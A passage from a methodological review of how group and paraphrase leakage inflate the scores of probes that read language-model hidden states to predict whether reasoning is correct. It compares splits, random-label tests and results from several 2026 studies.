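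There is good evidence that probes on hidden states copy labels in this way, though it comes from other tasks. In *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, Kirin (2026) used pairs of replies to the same request, of which a person had preferred one, and trained a probe to label each reply as preferred or rejected. The two replies in a pair follow the same conversation, so their hidden states are similar, but their labels are always opposite. Kirin first split the replies at random, and 74% of the test replies had their partner in the training data. The probe was right only 21.75% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. If it was right about half the time on replies without a partner in training, it must have given the partner's label for about 88% of the replies with one. When Kirin split the data by pair, accuracy rose to 54.9%.

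Similar pairs caused the same failure in *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026), where a probe at layer 8 scored 24% with a row-level split and 56% when both members of a pair were kept on the same side of the split. Paraphrases usually have the same label, so the same copying would raise the score, which is harder to notice. One of Kirin's probes had this problem too. It was trained on differences between the two hidden states in a pair, and the test set contained some of the same differences with the sign reversed. It scored 84.5%, compared with about 61% in the corrected experiment.

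However, these pairs share much of their text, while paraphrases share a meaning and perhaps a few words. Neither paper measured how well a probe can match one wording of a question to another, so the 90% in the example is hypothetical and may not be typical. Related rows also don't always inflate a score. For probes that detect corrupted reasoning, *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) reports that ordinary and grouped cross-validation agreed to within 0.003 AUROC, although detection was almost perfect with both, which left little room for inflation.

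### What each split keeps apart

This is group leakage, and it can occur wherever one source supplies several rows. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022) lists it among eight types of leakage, under the name "nonindependence between train and test samples". In one of the paper's examples, a study claimed to predict gene mutations in new patients from tissue images, but its training and test data contained images of the same patients. The journal version (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) counts 294 papers in 17 fields that were affected by leakage of any type.

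Their definition makes an exception for shared sources when the claim is about data with the same overlap. A company that reuses a fixed bank of exam questions might only need a probe that works on new attempts at those questions, and a row-level split would measure that fairly. But a claim that hidden states reveal whether reasoning is correct has to hold for questions the probe wasn't trained on. Carlson, Chavarriaga and colleagues (2025) make the same point about brain recordings in *The NERVE-ML (neural engineering reproducibility and validity essentials for machine learning) checklist*. Predicting the next second of a known patient's recording, that patient's recording on another day, and a new patient's recording are separate problems that need separate splits.

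The table lists five designs for reasoning chains. Its last column gives the accuracy of a probe that only copies labels, using the numbers from the worked example.

| Design | What it rules out | What can still leak | Label copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row-level split | Testing on the very rows used for training | Other chains and other wordings of the question | 90% |
| Question-grouped split, with each wording treated as its own question | Recall from other chains for the same wording | Rewordings of the question | 90% |
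| Held-out-wording test on seen questions | Recall of an exact wording | The question and its usual label | 90% or more |
| Paraphrase-grouped split | Recall of a question's label in any wording | Habits of phrasing shared by the whole dataset | 50% |
| New wording on new questions | Recall of the label, and reliance on the phrasing habits of the training data | Similarities between questions, such as topic or difficulty | 50% |

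The final design changes both the problems and the writing style between training and testing. For example, a researcher might train the probe on textbook problems in their original wording, then test it on other problems that a different writer has rephrased. If the score is lower than under a paraphrase-grouped split, the probe was relying partly on how the training problems were written. A paraphrase-grouped split can also let the probe benefit from similarities in topic and difficulty.

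Testing on held-out wordings of seen questions can leak even more than a row-level split. Suppose the probe trains on four paraphrases of each question and is tested on the fifth. No test wording occurs in the training data, but every test row has four siblings there. Copying the label of one sibling gives 90% accuracy, as before. Taking the majority label of all four gives about 94%, if each paraphrase departs from its question's usual outcome independently and with the same probability. A high score on this test shows that the probe still works when the wording changes, but not whether it detects correctness or recognizes the question.

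A question-grouped split is enough when a dataset contains no rewordings. Grouping by question is an old idea in language research. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026), a review of 257 papers, lists dependencies between training and test data as a recurring concern and splits by query as one of the proposed remedies.

*Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al* argues that ordinary cross-validation assumes independent rows from one distribution, and that grouping the split by person makes it depend on the data, so the usual theory may not carry over. The warning is fair, but a random split doesn't satisfy the assumption either, because five paraphrases of one question are not independent rows.

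A more practical objection is that grouping makes a probe look worse by giving it less varied training data. In the example, a row-level training set covers nearly all 200 questions, while a paraphrase-grouped one covers only 160. In *Detecting the impact of subject characteristics on machine learning-based diagnostic applications*, Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues (2019) found signs of this problem in medical data split by person, but it could not by itself explain the gap between random and by-person splits. They recommend collecting data from more people instead of returning to random splits.

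A single probe trained on four paraphrases of 160 questions can be tested on the fifth paraphrase of those questions and, separately, on the fifth paraphrase of 40 held-out questions. Both scores come from the same weights, so the amount of training data can't explain the difference between them. Rotating which 40 questions are held out lets every question appear in both tests.

### The surviving share

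One number can summarize how much of a score remains under the stricter split:

surviving share = (strict AUROC − 0.5) / (loose AUROC − 0.5)

If a probe scores 0.85 with a row-level split and 0.71 with a paraphrase-grouped one, 60% of its above-chance score survives (0.21/0.35). Without subtracting the chance score of 0.5, a probe that fell to chance under the grouped split would still appear to keep more than half of its score.

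The ratio is unreliable when the loose score is close to chance. A loose score of 0.55 and a strict score of 0.53 also give 60%, but an error of 0.02 in the strict score would change that to 20% or 100%. If the loose score is below 0.5, as in Kirin's experiment with opposite labels, the ratio is meaningless.

The missing 40% and the surviving 60% also don't necessarily show how much copying and genuine signal each contributed to the original score, because the two contributions often overlap. *Quantifying Subject-Identity Variance in Spectral EEG Features* used brain recordings to classify people as depressed or healthy. The per-person AUROC was 1.000 when recordings from the same person were on both sides of the split and 0.959 when they were not, so 92% of the margin above chance survived. But a classifier trained only to recognize individuals also reached 1.000 when each recognized person's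 known diagnosis was used as the prediction. Copying alone could therefore account for the whole score on the loose split, even though genuine signal accounted for most of the score on the strict one.

Conversely, a probe that can reduce its training loss by recognizing questions may learn less about correctness than it would from more varied data. For these reasons, it is best to treat the surviving share as a description of two test scores and to report both scores with it, because 60% of an AUROC of 0.95 and 60% of 0.60 have very different practical value.

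### Random labels for whole questions

A researcher can measure how much a probe can gain from recognizing questions under a given split by replacing the real labels with coin flips. Each question gets one random label, shared by all of its paraphrases and chains, and the researcher trains and tests the probe on the usual split. Since the random labels are unrelated to correctness, the average AUROC over many repetitions should be 0.5. If it is clearly higher, the probe is recognizing questions from the training set.

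Chaibub Neto and colleagues developed this test for medical recordings. They cite a review in which 28 of 62 diagnostic studies with repeated measurements had split individual records at random. In one experiment, they used voice recordings from 22 people, half of them with Parkinson's disease, and gave each person a random diagnosis. With a record-level split, the classifier typically predicted these random diagnoses with an AUROC of about 0.95. The AUROC for the real diagnoses was in the middle of the range for random ones, so the classifier had learned to recognize the speakers but had learned little or nothing about the disease. For a finger-tapping task with the same number of people, the AUROC for the real diagnoses was near the top of the range, which suggests that the classifier had also learned something about the disease.

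The scores for random labels fell as the number of people grew, because individuals became harder to tell apart. Likewise, a question should be harder for a probe to recognize among 10,000 than among 200. A large dataset therefore offers some protection, and the test can measure how much with little compute.

Hewitt and Liang's *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) applies a related idea to words. In its control tasks, each word gets a random label that it keeps wherever it occurs. A probe that predicts those labels well is memorizing words, since the language model can't have encoded labels that researchers made up afterwards. Hewitt and Liang used these labels to measure how much a probe can memorize, while random labels for whole questions show how much memorization raises a probe's score on a particular split.

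The labels have to be randomized by question, not by row. *The Model's Tell* (2026) shuffled labels row by row for probes that detect attempts to extract private text from a model's prompt. The AUROC fell to about 0.5, and the paper concludes that the original probes had not memorized specific samples. But after such a shuffle, related rows no longer share a label, so recognizing a related row doesn't help predict the label. The score would fall to 0.5 even if the original split leaked badly. The paper's separate tests on held-out content and attacks are better evidence against memorization.

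Each person in the medical studies had one diagnosis, but a question can have both correct and wrong chains. Giving all of a question's chains the same random label makes them agree every time, compared with 90% in the worked example, and so exaggerates the advantage of recognizing the question. One solution is to shuffle complete sets of labels between questions. A question whose five chains were right, right, wrong, right and right might exchange that pattern with a question whose chains were all wrong. This removes the link between a question and its outcomes but keeps the agreement among chains from the same question. Chaibub Neto and colleagues suggested restricted shuffles for problems like this but did not test them.

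A more direct check is to train a classifier to identify the question. *Identifying the signature of prospective motor control in children with autism* did the equivalent with movement data, and its classifier identified each participant perfectly. Perfect identification shows that a probe could copy labels, but not how much a correctness probe relies on doing so. The random-label test comes closer to measuring that reliance because it uses the same probe and the same kind of label.

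### A grouped split with the wrong groups

Both the split and the random-label test depend on a grouping key, the field that marks which rows belong together. *KinyaMed* (Bayizere, 2026) describes how badly this can go wrong in a project to judge the urgency of patients' messages in Kinyarwanda, the main language of Rwanda. For the first version of the data, a program made a million rows by combining 184 short symptom phrases in four languages with different openings, times and endings. The urgency label depended on the symptom phrase.

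One of the two test sets was supposed to be separate from the training data because it kept each "family" of rows on one side of the split. But the same phrase could occur in more than one family, and all 114,321 test rows contained a phrase from the training data. The usual checks correctly found that no test row appeared word for word in training and that no family was on both sides, but they didn't test whether the phrase that determined the label was also in training. A file generated with the split recorded that 100% of the test rows had leaked, but nobody had read that field.

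This mistake is easy to repeat with reasoning data. Grouping by chain keeps the steps of one attempt together, but different attempts at the same question can still be split between training and test. Grouping by a dataset's question number fails if the dataset lists a problem twice under different numbers. Holding out a whole topic fails if the same problem appears under both algebra and number theory. The random-label test won't catch these errors if it uses the same faulty key, because the two copies of a question then get unrelated labels. In Bayizere's data, assigning random labels by family could have missed the leak that assigning them by phrase would have exposed.

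Exact matching can't find rewordings, and simple similarity scores are not much better. A common one is the Jaccard index, the number of words two texts share divided by the number of distinct words across both. The two ticket questions at the start of this section share 5 of 25 words, so their index is 0.20. Changing the first question to six tickets at 15 dollars each makes it a different problem with a different answer, but its index with the original is 0.79. Bayizere had the same difficulty with two descriptions of fever and a rash, one from a patient and one from a relative. Their index was 0.40, far below the 0.85 threshold for near-duplicates, and only the project's writing records showed that they described the same condition.

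The safest method is therefore to record the source question whenever someone writes or generates a paraphrase. For existing datasets, researchers can look for questions with the same answer, the same numbers or similar meaning according to a language model, and check doubtful pairs by hand. If A matches B and B matches C, all three belong in one group. When in doubt, it makes sense to merge, because a missed match lets a test question into training, while merging unrelated questions only wastes a little data. It also makes sense to group problems that differ only in their numbers, because a model will often succeed or fail on all of them. Faulty paraphrases belong with their originals too, such as the 13 out of 400 in *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (2026) whose numbers differed from the original, although these may need a new answer key.

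After splitting, the researcher should count the groups that appear on both sides. Kirin requires this count to be zero, and a companion paper on predicting correct answers, *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), enforces the rule in code after group leakage had inflated earlier results. A count of zero is necessary, but Bayizere's data show that it can miss leakage when the grouping key puts related items in different groups.

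### Choosing a layer without using the test set

Even with a perfectly grouped split, a probe's score can be too high if the researcher uses the test questions to choose the probe. Kapoor and Narayanan count this as leakage too. With 33 equally good layers and a standard error of 2.8 percentage points, the highest-scoring layer would score almost 6 points too high on average if the errors were independent. Neighboring layers have similar hidden states, so the real bias is smaller, but it can still be as large as the differences that papers report.

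Nested cross-validation solves this with two rounds of splitting. With 200 questions, the outer round sets aside 40 for testing. The inner round uses the other 160 to cross-validate a probe for every combination of layer and penalty. The researcher picks the settings with the best average score, retrains on all 160 questions, and tests once on the 40. The procedure repeats until every question has been in the test set. Any rescaling or compression of the hidden states must also be fitted using only the training questions.

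Both rounds need to keep paraphrases together. A leaky inner split can't put a test question into training, but it favors layers where questions are easy to recognize, which may be the wrong layers for detecting mistakes. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* reports 24% accuracy at layer 8 and concludes from this result that scores from a leaky split shouldn't be used to choose a layer.

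### How much data there really is

Five chains for five wordings of one question provide less information than five chains for unrelated questions. Statisticians measure the loss with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here *m* is the number of rows per question and *ρ* is the correlation between rows for the same question. The effective sample size is the number of rows divided by the design effect. It tells us how many independent rows would estimate an average equally precisely. For *m* = 5 and *ρ* = 0.8, the design effect is 4.2, so 1,000 rows have an effective sample size of about 238.

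The worked example implies a correlation of 0.8 between siblings' labels. When half of the labels are "correct", the correlation equals the probability that siblings agree minus the probability that they disagree, or 0.9 − 0.1. For a probe's accuracy, *ρ* is the correlation between its successes on siblings, which a researcher can estimate from the test results. If *ρ* is also 0.8 and the probe is 75% accurate, the standard error for 1,000 rows is 2.8 points, compared with 1.4 points if the rows were independent. A single test set of 200 rows is equivalent to about 48 independent rows, with a standard error of more than 6 points.

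Adding more paraphrases barely increases the effective sample size. Fifty per question would produce 10,000 rows but an effective sample size of only 249, and no number of paraphrases could raise it above 250. Doubling the number of questions would double the effective sample size.

AUROC is not a simple average, so the formula is only a rough guide to its uncertainty. A question-level bootstrap estimates that uncertainty more directly. The researcher draws 200 questions with replacement from the 200 in the test results, includes all of a question's rows each time it is drawn, and computes the AUROC. The researcher repeats this several thousand times, and the middle 95% of the values form a confidence interval. Drawing individual rows would treat siblings as independent and usually make the interval too narrow. To compare two probes, *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*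 uses the same draws for both, so that an unusually easy sample of questions affects them equally.

No method of calculating intervals can make up for having very few questions. The test set in a later version of Bayizere's data had 17,942 rows, which came from nine sentences. Four of these sentences described critical cases, so misjudging every version of one of the four would change the share of critical cases detected by about 25 percentage points. Bayizere calculated that it would take 710 independent sentences to show that accuracy was above 82% if the true value was 86%. The project's evaluation program counts sentences instead of rows, and it withheld all results for this test set.

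## How far do scores fall when related examples are kept together?

In the largest direct comparison on reasoning chains, Subhnil and colleagues switched from a row-level split to a question-grouped one, and probes kept about 99% of their above-chance AUROC for one model and 98% for the other. On other tasks, scores dropped by up to 0.03 AUROC or about 4 points of accuracy. On two datasets where related rows have opposite labels, grouping related rows raised the score. None of these studies grouped paraphrases, so they measure the effect of training on the same question, document or pair that appears in the test set, and give only indirect evidence about the effect of training on a rewording.

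### 144,000 chains split two ways

Subhnil and colleagues ran the 4B and 8B versions of Qwen3, an open-weight reasoning model, on 35,854 hard mathematics problems. Of these, 32,031 came from the harder part of the DeepMath-103k collection and the rest from the two hardest levels of MATH. Each model made four attempts at nearly every problem, which gave 144,000 chains per model. About 80% of the 4B model's chains and 83% of the 8B model's were labeled correct.

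The probe was the small transformer over steps described earlier, with 15.5 million parameters for the 4B model and 17.1 million for the 8B model. Both splits held out about 30% of the chains. In the row-level split, 97.6% of the held-out chains had another chain for the same problem in the training data, compared with none in the question-grouped split.

| Model and score | Row-level split | Question-grouped split | Surviving share |
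|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, AUROC | 0.8165 | 0.8136 | 99% |
| 8B, AUROC | 0.8165 | 0.8088 | 98% |
| 4B, AUROC after controls | 0.7322 | 0.7291 | 99% |
| 8B, AUROC after controls | 0.7267 | 0.7221 | 98% |

To calculate the scores after controls, the researchers fitted a regression that predicts the probe's output from the chain's length, the problem's difficulty and source, the answer's length and whether the answer is a number. They then scored only the part of the output that the regression could not predict, a method called residualization. This lowered the AUROC by almost 0.09, while changing the split lowered it by less than 0.01.

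The AUROC drops of 0.003 for the 4B model and 0.008 for the 8B model may be noise. The researchers trained the probe five times on different question-grouped splits, and the AUROC had a standard deviation of 0.005 for the 4B model and 0.008 for the 8B model. For the row-level split, they report one figure per model, with no interval or spread over repeated runs.

The published counts suggest that the labels of other chains for the same problem reveal a good deal about a chain's own label, so a lack of information to copy probably doesn't explain the small gap. The 4B model's 28,699 wrong chains came from about 11,300 problems, so a problem with any wrong chains had about 2.5 of them on average, usually out of four. These averages alone imply that when one chain is wrong, a second chain for the same problem is wrong between 55% and 81% of the time, compared with 20% for chains in general.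 Predicting a chain's label from the second chain's label alone would give an AUROC between 0.72 and 0.88.

However, the probe's AUROC on new problems, 0.81, is already in that range. A probe that recognized a problem and copied a label might have gained little by doing so, because the copied label and the prediction it would otherwise have made both depend partly on how hard the problem is. The result therefore shows that leakage barely inflated the AUROC, but not that the probe was unable to recognize problems. A random-label test, with one coin flip per problem, could show whether it was able to, but the paper does not report one.

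### Where the leakage may have mattered

AUROC can stay stable while results change for particular kinds of chain. Subhnil and colleagues sorted the wrong chains by letting the model continue from many points along each one, usually eight times per point and sometimes 16. Just over half were "capability gaps", where the model almost never reached the right answer from any point. A little under 40% were what the paper calls PITs, where the model could still recover up to some step but not from then on. The rest were "near misses", where it could still recover at every point tested.

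The researchers counted a wrong chain as missed if, at its final step, the probe gave it at least a 50% chance of being correct.

| Wrong chains missed by the probe | 4B, row-level | 4B, question-grouped | 8B, row-level | 8B, question-grouped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gaps | 71.7% | 71.7% | 79.5% | 79.7% |
| PITs (lost at one step) | 74.2% | 71.4% | 82.3% | 81.5% |
| Near misses | 46.9% | 49.0% | 52.2% | 46.6% |

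These rates are high even though the probe is well calibrated. Four fifths of all chains are correct, so a calibrated probe's estimate falls below 50% only when there is strong evidence of an error. A monitor with that cutoff would miss most of the wrong chains, including about four in five of the 8B model's PITs.

The researchers then tested whether the probe still missed PITs more often than near misses after controlling for length, answer position, difficulty and the best chance of success along the chain. They had decided in advance to count a difference only if it exceeded 8 percentage points. For the 4B model, the difference after these controls was 3.7 points with the question-grouped split (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 6.4) and 8.5 points with the row-level split (6.1 to 11.0). Using only the row-level split would therefore have put the difference above the threshold, although it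 was well below the threshold on new problems. For the 8B model, the difference was about 12 points with both splits.

It's not clear that label copying caused the change. A probe that recognizes a problem the model usually solves should score the occasional wrong chain too high. This should especially affect near misses, since the model could have solved those problems. The 8B model's results fit this explanation, because the probe's miss rate on near misses was 5.6 points higher with the row-level split. But for the 4B model it was 2.1 points lower. There were no repeated runs of the row-level split, so some of these changes could come from the random choice of training data.

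The same paper also compares how well two probes find the step where a PIT became hopeless. One probe was trained on the success rates of continuations and the other on final answers. On all 818 test chains, the first probe led by 6.1 percentage points, with an interval that excluded zero, but it had trained on about two thirds of those chains. On chains from problems held out of its training, the interval for its lead excluded zero in only one of five runs.

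The average lead on the held-out problems was still about 6 points, so smaller test sets may explain the loss of significance. A lead of 4.3 points did disappear on held-out problems in a version of the experiment that added statistics about the model's next-token predictions. Even that isn't a clean test of leakage, because the researchers have no record of which chains the second probe trained on.

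### What the surviving score can do

If most of a score remains when related examples are kept together, leakage does not explain most of it, but a predictor without hidden states might do nearly as well. Subhnil and colleagues built a surface baseline from eleven features of the chain's text, such as the frequency of checking or backtracking, the position of the final answer, and the number and length of sentences. On held-out problems, this baseline reached an AUROC of 0.778 for the 4B model and 0.773 for the 8B model.

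The probe beat the text classifier by 0.035 for one model and 0.036 for the other. Both leads were clearly above zero, but the researchers had required 0.05 before they would credit the hidden states with extra information, so the probe failed their test for both models. That threshold is a judgment about what size of difference matters. Adding the probe's score to the text features still raised their AUROC by about 0.04, so the probe did contribute something. The choice of text classifier affected the comparison about as much. A logistic regression on the same eleven features scored 0.755 and 0.738, and the probe would have passed against that weaker baseline.

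Locating the decisive step was harder. PITs tend to become hopeless late, at a median of 70% of the way through the chain for the 4B model and 75% for the 8B model, so a simple rule is to always guess a step at a fixed fraction of the chain's length. On 2,289 held-out PITs from the 4B model, this guess was within two steps of the labeled step 46.9% of the time. A probe trained specifically to find that step was within two steps 46.3% of the time, and it did not beat the rule in any of ten runs.

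Averaging five such probes gave a 2.6-point lead with one way of weighting the training data and an unclear result with the other. For the 8B model, the only probe tested was one trained on continuation success rates. It was right 42.9% of the time, compared with 50.3% for the length rule.

The labels limit how well any probe could do here. The researchers estimated each point's chance of success from 4 to 16 continuations and tested only about every second step, so the labeled step may be wrong. They suspect that this matters more than a large error in how they read the hidden states. They padded shorter texts at the start so that several could run together but did not shift the reading positions to match, so the probes read up to 512 tokens too early, often in an earlier step than intended.

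The researchers did not repeat any experiment with corrected positions. Both splits used the same stored hidden states, so the error shouldn't favor either one. It may still have lowered the AUROC in both, and hidden states read from the correct positions could contain more information about either the answer or which problem is being solved.

The training labels affect which kind of mistake a probe scores lower. Given a random PIT and a random near miss from the 8B model, the probe trained on final answers scored the PIT higher with probability 0.76. For a probe that read the same hidden states but was trained partly on continuation success rates, the probability was 0.40. The two probes' training also differed in other ways, so the labels may not explain the whole reversal.

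### Questions about the same document

*Confidently Wrong* (Wang, 2026) tested a different kind of overlap, between questions about the same document. Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B answered numerical questions about extracts from company reports, working step by step in at most 400 tokens. Qwen3's long reasoning mode was off. Each question supplied one chain, but one of the two datasets, TAT-QA, had 1,138 questions about only 278 documents. A random split would therefore put questions about the same tables and text in both the training and test sets.

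Wang found that putting questions about the same document in both the training and test sets raised the AUROC by up to 0.03. When all questions about a document stayed together, the probes scored between 0.73 and 0.75 on TAT-QA. The paper doesn't give the scores for row-level splits, so the share of the signal that survives can only be estimated. If the row-level score was the full 0.03 above a grouped score of 0.74, 89% of the above-chance signal survives.

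An error of 0.03 would matter little to the paper's main finding but could change some of the others. The main finding concerns confident answers, meaning those the model repeated in all eight further attempts. On the larger dataset, FinQA, the probe separated right from wrong confident answers with an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.77. The best single signal from the model's output, such as token probabilities or the model's reply when asked whether its answer was true, reached 0.55 to 0.62. The probe's lead was at least 0.13 for every model.

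On TAT-QA as a whole, the probe scored about the same as a classifier that combined four output signals. The probe's score was 0.732 on Qwen3, 0.751 on Llama and 0.733 on Gemma, while the classifier's was 0.735, 0.758 and 0.704. If a row-level split had added 0.03 to the probe's scores, the probe would have been ahead on all three models. The classifier's scores might have risen too, but probably by less, because four numbers are unlikely to identify a document as well as the probe's vector of about 4,000.

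Wang also trained a probe on a copy of Qwen3-8B with random weights, which cannot have learned anything about finance or arithmetic. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.625 on 800 FinQA questions, and Wang uses that score as the baseline instead of 0.5. But this test split the data by question rather than by document, so part of the 0.625 may itself come from leakage. If 0.625 were the right baseline, an AUROC of 0.74 would be only 0.115 above it, less than half its 0.24 margin over 0.5.

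### Planted errors

A third comparison, in Jia and Mu's *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), used reasoning chains with deliberate errors. Jia and Mu took questions that Gemma-2-9B had answered correctly, changed one reasoning step, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. If "3 more apples" became "7 more apples", for example, the model might reach a wrong total, ignore the change or correct it. They varied the kind and position of the error to get up to 15 continuations per question, so a row-level split would put closely related continuations in both the training and test sets.

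Their probes read hidden states at three tokens around the planted error. The best one predicted with 86.2% accuracy whether the model would follow the error to a wrong answer. The other two responses ended in the right answer, so this is close to predicting ordinary correctness, but only for chains containing an error that the model didn't write. Another probe distinguished all three responses with 75.3% accuracy.

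Grouping by the original question changed accuracy by less than 2 percentage points. Jia and Mu conclude that the probes detect the model's behavior and not "question-level artifacts", which is a little too strong for the three-way probe. Always guessing the most common response would have been right about 67% of the time, and the probe beat that by about 8 points on the grouped split. If the row-level split had added nearly 2 points, leakage would account for almost a fifth of the probe's margin on that split.

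The same paper reports a much bigger drop, unrelated to the split: accuracy on the same hidden states fell from 99.9% to 75.0% when Jia and Mu had a language model relabel the responses. Their original labels came from keyword rules, such as treating "wait" or "actually" as a sign of self-correction. Some of the planted errors contained correction words themselves, so the labels partly recorded which kind of error the researchers had inserted, and the probes could predict that almost perfectly. A question-grouped split can't detect this kind of problem, because the same planted wording occurs in every group.

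### A corrected result for looped models

Kirin's *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* revises results that leakage had affected. A looped model passes each token through the same stack of layers several times, four in this case. One probe ranked finished answers to the same question by quality, and the test measured how often its top-ranked answer was among the best.

An earlier version of the paper reported 66.9% for this probe, on a split where the identifiers of 195 mathematics items appeared on both sides. Without those items, the figure was 62.7%. This 4.2-point fall is the largest in any of these comparisons, but leakage may account for only part of it. Kirin also changed how the test scores ties, which lowered results by 0.6 to 0.8 points. And the identifiers came from row numbers that repeated across subjects, so two items with the same identifier were not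 necessarily the same question. Kirin doesn't report the success rate of random guessing on that split, so we can't calculate how much of the probe's advantage over guessing survived.

In a smaller experiment with a clean split by question, probes trained on shuffled labels chose one of the best answers 33% to 42% of the time, compared with 28% for random choice. Kirin could not explain this. There were only four such tests, each with a single shuffle, but they are a reason to compare a probe with the same probe trained on shuffled labels, as well as with theoretical chance.

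The revised paper's tests of correctness group all answers by question. On synthetic logic puzzles, a probe on the first 48 tokens of reasoning, before the model had stated an answer, reached an AUROC of 0.758. The test had 412 answers to 165 questions, and only 45 of the answers were wrong. On a second set of puzzles that needed more steps, the same kind of probe reached 0.683.

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* also compares correct and wrong answers to the same question. A probe can't succeed here by memorizing one label per question, because it would give both answers the same score. The probe ranked the correct answer higher in 74% of 73 pairs from the second set of puzzles (95% confidence interval 64% to 83%). It did so in 53% of pairs on GSM8K and 57% on a second version of the model, and both results could be chance. The paper therefore gives good evidence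 of a signal that leakage can't explain on one kind of puzzle, but the evidence elsewhere is uncertain.

Kirin's results also varied between equally strict splits. On the second set of puzzles, adding the hidden states to a baseline with facts about the question raised the AUROC by 0.052 to 0.064, depending on how the questions were assigned to cross-validation folds. The interval for this gain excluded zero in 16 of the 31 assignments. A single comparison between a loose and a strict split could easily differ by 0.01 because of fold assignment alone.

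### Why the gaps differ

The two largest gaps came from datasets in which related rows have opposite labels, so copying a related row's label pushed accuracy far below chance. One is Kirin's set of paired replies. The other is NQ-Swap, which pairs each question's original passage with an altered one and was used for the result in *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*.

| Study | Rows kept together | What the probe predicts | Loose split | Strict split |
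|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subhnil and colleagues, 4B | Chains for one problem | Right final answer | AUROC 0.817 | AUROC 0.814 |
| Subhnil and colleagues, 8B | Chains for one problem | Right final answer | AUROC 0.817 | AUROC 0.809 |
| Wang, TAT-QA | Questions about one document | Right numerical answer | Up to 0.03 higher | AUROC 0.73 to 0.75 |
| Jia and Mu | Continuations for one question | Response to a planted error | Within 2 points | Accuracy 75% to 86% |
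| *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* | Answers under one identifier | Best of several finished answers | 66.9% | 62.7% |
| *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* | Two versions of one question | Conflict between passage and memory | Accuracy 24.4% | Accuracy 56% |
| Kirin, preference probe | Two replies to one request | Reply a person preferred | Accuracy 21.75% | Accuracy 54.9% |

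A simple model shows why the gaps can differ so much in size and direction. Suppose that a probe copies the label of a related training row for a share *q* of the test rows, and otherwise does as well as it would on new groups. Let *a* be the probability that the copied label is right. Then

loose accuracy − strict accuracy = q(a − strict accuracy)

In NQ-Swap, a copied label is always wrong, so *a* is 0. The drop from 56% to 24.4% then implies that the probe copied labels for about 56% of the test rows. On a dataset where related rows agree 85% of the time and strict accuracy is 75%, the same amount of copying would put the loose score only 5.6 points above the strict score. If related rows agreed 75% of the time, the two scores would be equal even if the probe copied a label for every row.

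A small gap is therefore weak evidence that a probe doesn't use the question's identity. The gap may be small only because a copied label predicts correctness no better than the probe's own estimate. This could well be true of the Qwen3 chains, where a sibling's label and the probe had similar predictive power. In studies where the strict score is close to chance and the model solves each question either every time or never, the same copying would cause a large gap.

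The share *q* should depend on how easily the probe can distinguish groups. Subhnil and colleagues trained on roughly 25,000 problems with the question-grouped split and even more with the row-level split, which makes each problem hard to memorize. Wang's TAT-QA questions came from only 278 documents, fewer than the number of weights in the linear probe, and the gap was larger. Jia and Mu compressed more than 10,000 numbers into 128 before training, which left their probes less capacity to memorize questions.

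Parameter count alone is a poor guide to the size of the gap. The Qwen3 probe was by far the largest, with more than 15 million parameters, but it showed almost no gap. Its training stopped early, after at most 20 passes through the data, which limits memorization. The similarity between related rows probably matters too. Two rows from NQ-Swap share most of their text, while two long attempts at one problem may have little in common by the time the probe reads their final steps. These studies differ in too many ways to show which factor matters most.

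None of the studies in the table reports a paraphrase-grouped split. Subhnil and colleagues checked that their problems did not also appear in several well-known test sets, but they only looked for identical text, ignoring spacing and capital letters, and they acknowledge that this would miss rewordings. If their collection contains the same problem in two wordings, the question-grouped split treats each wording as a separate problem.

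Such rewordings probably had little effect on their AUROC. Sharing exact problems raised the score by less than 0.01, and a few undetected paraphrases should add even less, because chains for two wordings of a problem should be no easier to match than chains for exactly the same problem. This inference rests on one model family, one type of probe and hard mathematics. It is weak evidence about a dataset with 200 questions in five wordings each, where a linear probe has far fewer questions to tell apart.

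## Does the signal survive when the wording changes?

No published study appears to have tested a correctness probe on generated reasoning chains with a paraphrase-grouped split. The question-grouped tests by Subhnil and colleagues and by Jia and Mu come closest. Other researchers have mostly reworded short answers and single statements, and their results range from almost no loss of signal to a steep decline.

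Much depends on what they reworded. With the ticket question, whose answer is 50, a researcher could change any of three things:

| What changes | Example | Does the old label still hold? |
|---|---|---|
| A supplied answer | "They pay 50" becomes "Simply put, they pay 50" | Yes, the answer is still right |
| The question | "How much do they pay?" becomes "What is the total cost to the family?" | Not necessarily, because the model writes a new chain |
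| The reasoning chain | "Five tickets cost 60" becomes "The price of five tickets is 60" | Yes, if the whole chain is rewritten and keeps its final answer; not necessarily, if the model continues from a rewritten part |

### Rewording a supplied answer

*The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested a probe on reworded answers to new questions. It used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions about common misconceptions, with one correct and one wrong answer to each. Qwen2-7B processed these answers but did not generate them. The probe used the hidden state of the last token at layer 20 of 28.

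Cho and colleagues made four more versions of each answer by putting "The answer is:", "To be precise,", "In other words," or "Simply put," in front of it. With the originals, this gave 8,170 hidden states. They trained the probe on original answers to some questions and tested it on prefixed answers to different questions. It reached an AUROC of 0.926, which they describe as a 7.2% degradation.

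The 7.2% drop is measured from 0.998, the probe's AUROC on the same answers it was trained on, so it combines the effects of overfitting, new questions and new wording. Measuring the drop from the probe's score on original answers to unseen questions would isolate the effect of wording. Cho and colleagues report that score elsewhere in the paper.

| Starting point | Starting AUROC | Share that survives at 0.926 |
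|---|---|---|
| Original answers used in training | 0.998 | 86% |
| Original answers to unseen questions, main results | 0.94 | 97% |
| Original answers to unseen questions, appendix | 0.910 to 0.916 | 102% to 104% |

Cho and colleagues report different scores for the same model in the main text and the appendix, and they do not explain the difference. With either score as the baseline, the new wording lowered the score by at most about 0.014, which is within the variation between test folds. The result also can't come from recognizing hard questions, because every question has both a correct and a wrong answer.

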